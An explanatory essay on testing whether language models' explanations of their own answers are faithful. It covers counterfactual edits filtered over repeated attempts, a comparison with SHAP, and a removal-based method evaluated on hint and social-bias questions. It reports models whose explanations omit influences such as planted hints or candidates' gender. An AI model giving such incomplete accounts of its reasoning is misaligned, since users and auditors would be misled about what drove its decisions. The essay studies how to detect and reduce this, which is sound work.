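chance of at least one valid edit in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

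If 40% of attempts are valid, the chance that six attempts all fail is 0.6⁶ = 0.047, so the chance of at least one success is 95.3%. With five attempts it is 92.2%. For any target, the number of attempts needed, *n*, is the logarithm of the acceptable chance of failure divided by the logarithm of 1 − *p*, rounded up, where *p* is the share of attempts that are valid. For a 95% target, this gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.6 = 5.9, which rounds up to six.

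### When the attempts fail together

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, because a model that gets the request wrong once will probably get it wrong again. On the food recalls, Randl and colleagues found that all three models could pick out the important words but didn't consistently replace them with words for a different type of hazard. Llama 3 changed "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, so the label stayed the same. The Gemma models often just put "salmonella" in bold. Sampling Llama 3 again might produce listeria, then campylobacter, and both edits would fail because these are biological hazards too.

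Some texts are also harder to edit than others. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of success for half of the texts and a 10% chance for the other half. The average is still 40%, but six attempts produce a valid edit for only 73% of the texts, and reaching 95% takes 22 attempts. In the extreme case, 40% of texts always succeed and 60% never do, so extra attempts don't help.

The 11% for Gemma 2B is an average over 200 recalls that surely varied in difficulty, so the figures in the last column of the table are probably too optimistic. It's safer to measure the result directly by collecting six candidates for each of 50 texts and counting how many texts got at least one valid edit.

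Repeated failures also lower the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed. In the example with easy and hard texts, a text that has failed six times is almost certainly hard, so the seventh attempt has about a 10% chance of success rather than 40%. Changing the request then makes more sense than repeating it. Randl and colleagues suggest naming the edit's target class, which might have stopped Llama 3 from replacing one bacterium with another.

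### The comparison with SHAP

*Mind the Gap* reports that sampling and checking was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that scores each word by its average effect on the answer across many combinations of the other words. Trying all these combinations makes SHAP slow. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, it takes a couple of hundred calls to the model or more, depending partly on the length of the text.

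Each edit takes two calls, one to write it and one to check it, so six attempts take at most 12 calls. If the tester stops at the first success and 40% of attempts are valid, the average is about five. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in calls, because writing out a whole text takes longer than returning a label.

The two methods give different information, though. SHAP scores every word in the original text, while a valid edit gives one alternative text that gets a different answer. The edit is more useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what would get the loan approved, and it takes less compute. But an auditor can't learn from an edit that raises the income whether the applicant's postcode had any influence.

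### What a filtered edit is worth

If a model answers "no" to one résumé and reliably answers "yes" to an edited one, the edit shows a change that alters the model's answer, however many attempts it took to find. It doesn't show that the model understands its own decisions, because random changes will eventually produce an edit that works. After filtering, users see only valid edits, so any model would score 100% on them. Self-knowledge should be judged by the validity rate of first attempts, preferably compared with another model's first attempts on the same texts. If a company reports that its explanations are 95% valid, a reader should ask how many attempts it allowed, since a model with 40% validity per attempt can reach that figure with six.

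Filtering can also let an edit pass by chance. Suppose an edit has no real effect, but the model's answer changes at random 5% of the time. One such edit has a 5% chance of passing, but with six, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. Checking for this takes little compute. Before showing anyone the edit that passed, the tester repeats the question several times with both the original and the edited text, at the model's normal temperature. A higher temperature helps only when generating candidate edits.

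The edit that passes may not be the most informative one either. Complete rewrites change the answer more easily than small edits do, so a tester who stops at the first success will tend to collect rewrites. In the earlier study, the valid food-recall edits stayed close to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. But Gemma 2B's valid edits to film reviews scored 0.53, so checking validity alone would have let through some heavy rewriting. It is better to generate a fixed number of candidates, keep all that pass and show the smallest, or the smallest that the user could act on.

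The rejected candidates are also worth keeping. Llama 3's failed edit shows that its label for that recall didn't depend on which of the two bacteria was involved. If raising an applicant's income by £15,000 reverses a decision but raising it by £5,000 doesn't, the failed edit helps show that the decision changes somewhere between those amounts.

A more elaborate approach uses the test score to improve the explanation. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a written explanation by contradicting its content and checking whether the model's prediction shifts. They then repeatedly revise both the explanation and the prompt that requests it to maximise the score. Scores rose consistently on three datasets, as one would expect from this procedure. The explanations also moved closer to human ones, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. To show that the explanations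 are more faithful, a tester would need to score them on a test that was not used to revise them.

### Removing what the explanation left out

Checking edits can't repair an explanation that leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step remedy that modifies the input and leaves the explanation unchanged.

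1. A helper model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills.
2. The main model answers the question and explains its answer. The helper marks which concepts the explanation gives as reasons.
3. The helper deletes every other concept from the question and keeps the rest of the wording.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a fresh session. The user gets this second answer, with its new explanation.

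If a hiring model's explanation cites only skills, the second question leaves out age and gender, so neither can directly influence the second answer. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or guessing which hidden influence to look for.

Luo and colleagues tried it on two sets of questions. The first set had multiple-choice questions followed by a hint, such as a remark that the user likes a particular option, which the researchers had picked at random. They used about 100 questions per model where the hint had changed the answer. The second set had 100 questions from the social-bias benchmark that Matton and colleagues had used. The table gives the correlation between the concepts' effects on the answer and how often the explanations cite them, so 1 is best. The extra instruction told the model to ignore the user's opinion or, for the bias questions, to cite exactly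 the factors that affected its answer.

| Questions and model | Ordinary prompt | Extra instruction | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Hints, Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Bias, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Bias, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Bias, Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The results with hints are clear, but this is an easy case because each input had only two parts, the question and the hint. Deleting an uncited hint leaves only an ordinary question. Before the hints were removed, the explanations misled a second model that used them to predict the first model's answers to related questions, but after removal they helped it somewhat.

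A third measure, the share of hint-driven answers whose explanations cite the hint, rose to a perfect score from 0.23 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma. Luo and colleagues prove that this improvement follows by definition. The method deletes every uncited hint, so only cited hints can still change an answer, even though the models are no more open about hints than before.

On the bias questions, the gains were small for both Qwen models and larger for Gemma, but all the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapping. The number of hidden influences fell by about half for Gemma (from 19 to 10) and the larger Qwen (from 12 to 6), but rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller Qwen.

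Luo and colleagues trace this failure to explanations that vary between runs. If a model cites a concept in a share *s* of its explanations, two runs disagree about it with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). GPT-3.5 cited age in 62% of its explanations of the original nursing question, so two runs would disagree 47% of the time. When they did, the method would delete the candidates' ages in only one of the runs, so the model would be answering two different questions. Across all concepts, the average disagreement was 11.4% for the smaller Qwen, 7.7% for the larger one and 6.2% for Gemma.

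Removal also does not fix unsound explanations, which cite concepts that had no influence. If a model cited every concept, removal would leave the question unchanged. To deal with this, Luo and colleagues combined removal with a method that splits the question into parts and has the model answer each part in a separate session. The combination raised the correlation to 0.89 for the smaller Qwen and 0.84 for the larger, but for Gemma it did slightly worse than removal alone.

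### The user gets a different answer

The method replaces the model's first answer with one that fits the explanation better, and leaves the first answer unexplained. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is justified because hidden influences are often things that shouldn't affect the decision, such as gender in hiring. They don't report how often the answer changed or whether the new answers were more accurate. Accuracy probably improved on the questions with hints, since a hint that points to a random option is usually wrong.

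In other cases, the uncited information should affect the answer. For the patient with anorexia, removing the mental status, which Claude's explanations never cited, would give the doctor the recommendation for in-patient care with an explanation that seemed complete. In the bake-sale question, deleting the mention of the men's wealth would make the GPT models more likely to call one of them incompetent.

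Removing uncited details does not protect anyone from a bias that the explanation discloses. If the explanation cites gender, gender stays in the question and keeps its influence. An uncited detail can also remain inside a cited one. For example, if the explanation cites leadership but not gender, a résumé that mentions captaining the women's chess club still reveals the candidate's gender.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a sufficiency test, since they keep only what the explanation cited and ask again, so it seems a mistake to discard the comparison between the two answers. If the answers agree over several runs, the cited facts were enough to produce the first answer, and the user can be given that answer with more confidence in its explanation. If they disagree, something uncited probably mattered, or the deletion changed the meaning of what was left. A person should look at what the helper removed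 and decide whether it was a prejudice or a relevant fact. The second answer may well be the better one to use in hiring, but substituting it automatically in medicine would be dangerous.

### When no candidate passes

The tester should set the maximum number of attempts in advance. If all of them fail, the tester should tell the user that no explanation passed and how many were tried, and should not present the one that came closest as the reason. For a loan applicant, the message could be: "We tested twelve changes to your application and none changed the result. We don't know which change would."

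The message shouldn't tell the applicant that nothing would change the result. Even if the attempts were independent, twelve failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 22% per attempt. The message can list the changes that failed, because the applicant may be about to spend a year making one of them. If the decision is important, a person should review it without relying on the model's stated reasons.
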